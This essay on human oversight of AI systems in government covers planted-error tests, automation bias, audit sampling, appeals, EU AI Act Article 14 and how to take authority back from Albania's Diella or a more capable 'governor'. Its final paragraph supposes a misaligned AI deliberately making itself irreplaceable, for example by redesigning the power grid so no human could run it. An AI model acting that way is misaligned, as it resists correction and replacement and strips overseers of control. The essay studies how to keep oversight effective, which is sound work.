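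A better test is to plant errors. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The grant office could slip 50 faulty drafts a year into an official's pile and stop any that she signs from taking effect. If she catches only five of the 50, her signature is a formality rather than a real check. This works for today's limited systems, but nobody could plant errors as subtle as those a governor far more capable than any human might make.

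### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Even experts tend to follow a machine's bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. However, tools that advise judges on bail have had little effect on their decisions.

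People may also lose the skill they need to check the AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the fall came within months. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

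If the same happens to officials, their sign-off will get worse as the system gets better. An official who sees one faulty draft a year gets little practice at spotting faults and may approve a draft with a serious one. The grant office could reduce this problem by continuing to send 5% of applications to officials who decide them without AI. This would keep the officials in practice and preserve the comparison from the third stage.

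### How many errors an audit finds

Once nobody signs each ruling, auditors can examine a random sample. Suppose the system makes ten grave errors in a year and auditors examine 5% of its rulings. The chance that they examine at least one of the ten is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

This assumes that auditors recognise every grave error they see. If they recognise one only 30% of the time, the chance of catching any given error falls from 5% to 1.5%, and the chance of catching at least one of the ten becomes

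1 − 0.985^10 ≈ 14%

Examining more rulings helps if the auditors are good. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one error, the office would have to examine 26% of rulings if its auditors were perfect, and 86% if they recognised 30% of errors. In either case, up to nine other errors could remain uncaught.

The second calculation also assumes that auditors who miss one error might recognise the next. If all ten errors have the same cause, the auditors may recognise either all of them or none. If there is a 30% chance that they understand the cause, even examining every ruling would give only a 30% chance of catching any error. This is the more likely situation with a far more capable governor, so finding auditors who think differently would be much more useful than hiring more of the same kind.

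Random audits are also inefficient when errors cluster. Auditors can review more of the high-stakes cases, or those where a second AI system disagrees with the ruling, as long as they still pick some cases at random to find errors nobody expected.

### Appeals as a source of evidence

An appeal lets someone correct a ruling, and it also draws attention to a ruling that a person with a strong motive to find mistakes thinks is wrong. The losing party in Quebec looked up every citation, which an auditor checking random cases might not have done.

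Who should hear an appeal depends on what it is about. An official can decide whether the system used a photograph of the wrong roof. Judges can decide whether it broke the law, and people can judge whether it gave too little weight to family life. If the dispute is about a forecast, a panel would do better with help from another developer's AI system, because a copy of the original would probably repeat its mistake. An appeal against an irreversible ruling must be heard before the ruling takes effect, unless waiting would be more dangerous.

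The government will win some cases it should lose if it alone has a capable AI advocate. If only rich appellants have one, reversal rates will partly reflect who could pay. A government could give every appellant free use of an advocate from a different developer, with access to the same file, but appealing would then take almost no effort. If the share of grant applicants who appeal rose from 1% to 20%, the office would face 4,000 appeals a year instead of 200, and ministers would be tempted to automate the hearings as well.

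Reversal rates are easy to misread. In 2023 private insurers in Medicare refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to KFF, an American health research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of those. This doesn't mean that 81.7% of all refusals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. If we count every reversal as an error, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from about 10%, if all the refusals that nobody appealed were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong. (Some reversals also follow new evidence, so the original refusal may have been reasonable.)

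A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous, because it can mean either that the rulings are good or that appeal judges defer to the system. To tell the difference, the government would need independent reviewers to examine a random sample of the cases that nobody appealed, as well as some that appellants lost.

People may also fail to appeal for reasons unrelated to the ruling. In the AKSHI case, IntelliNews reports, prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen tenders. Anyone who counted only the remaining appeals would have thought those tenders uncontroversial. Evidence can also be lost without threats, as in Robodebt, where the government dropped individual debts before a court could rule on its method. Appeal judges should therefore publish their decisions and be able to rule on a method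 even after the government has backed down in one case.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

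These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as helping judges apply the law or deciding who gets public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

The list includes some uses of AI in arbitration and border control, but it doesn't obviously include choosing the winner of a tender or deciding whether to close a country's borders. Albania is not yet in the EU, so the Act doesn't bind its government in any case.

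Article 14 is mostly about making oversight possible. It sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a government could supply a stop button and a trained official without knowing whether the official would press it in time. Regulators could ask for the results of planted-error tests as evidence that oversight is effective. If the governor were far more capable, overseers might be unable to understand its limits, as Article 14 requires, and that would be a good legal reason not to use it.

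### Taking authority back

Every stage depends on the government being able to return to the previous one. The law may let a minister switch the system off at any time, but she also needs people who can do its work.

Suppose the grant office has kept only enough staff to decide 5% of applications. If the minister switches the system off, about 365 applications a week will go undecided, and after twelve weeks the backlog will be almost 4,400. The office could hire more people, but they would need training, and the officials who could train them may have retired. A minister who finds a serious flaw in the system will then be tempted to keep using it.

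The government can prepare for this by switching the system off for a week every year to see what breaks. It can keep its records in a form that people and other systems can use, and make the system's authority expire on a fixed date unless parliament renews it. It should also plan for losing the system against its will. ABC Color reports that Diella uses technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Union's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) mentions technological dependency among the concerns about Albania's wider use of AI.

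Albania could remove Diella fairly easily now. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice it uses, has asked a court to suspend it as minister, saying she agreed to appear only as an assistant on the services portal, according to Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). If she won, tenders would probably continue. Removing Diella would be harder once it held the files of every company that bids for government contracts.

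Taking authority back from a far more capable governor would do even more harm. Once it had managed epidemics, budgets and the power grid for ten years, returning those jobs to people might cause many deaths, even if the governor had started making serious mistakes. A misaligned governor could also deliberately make itself hard to replace, for example by redesigning the grid so that no human could run it. Before each extension of authority, the government would therefore have to check that people could still take over the work, and refuse the extension if they could not.
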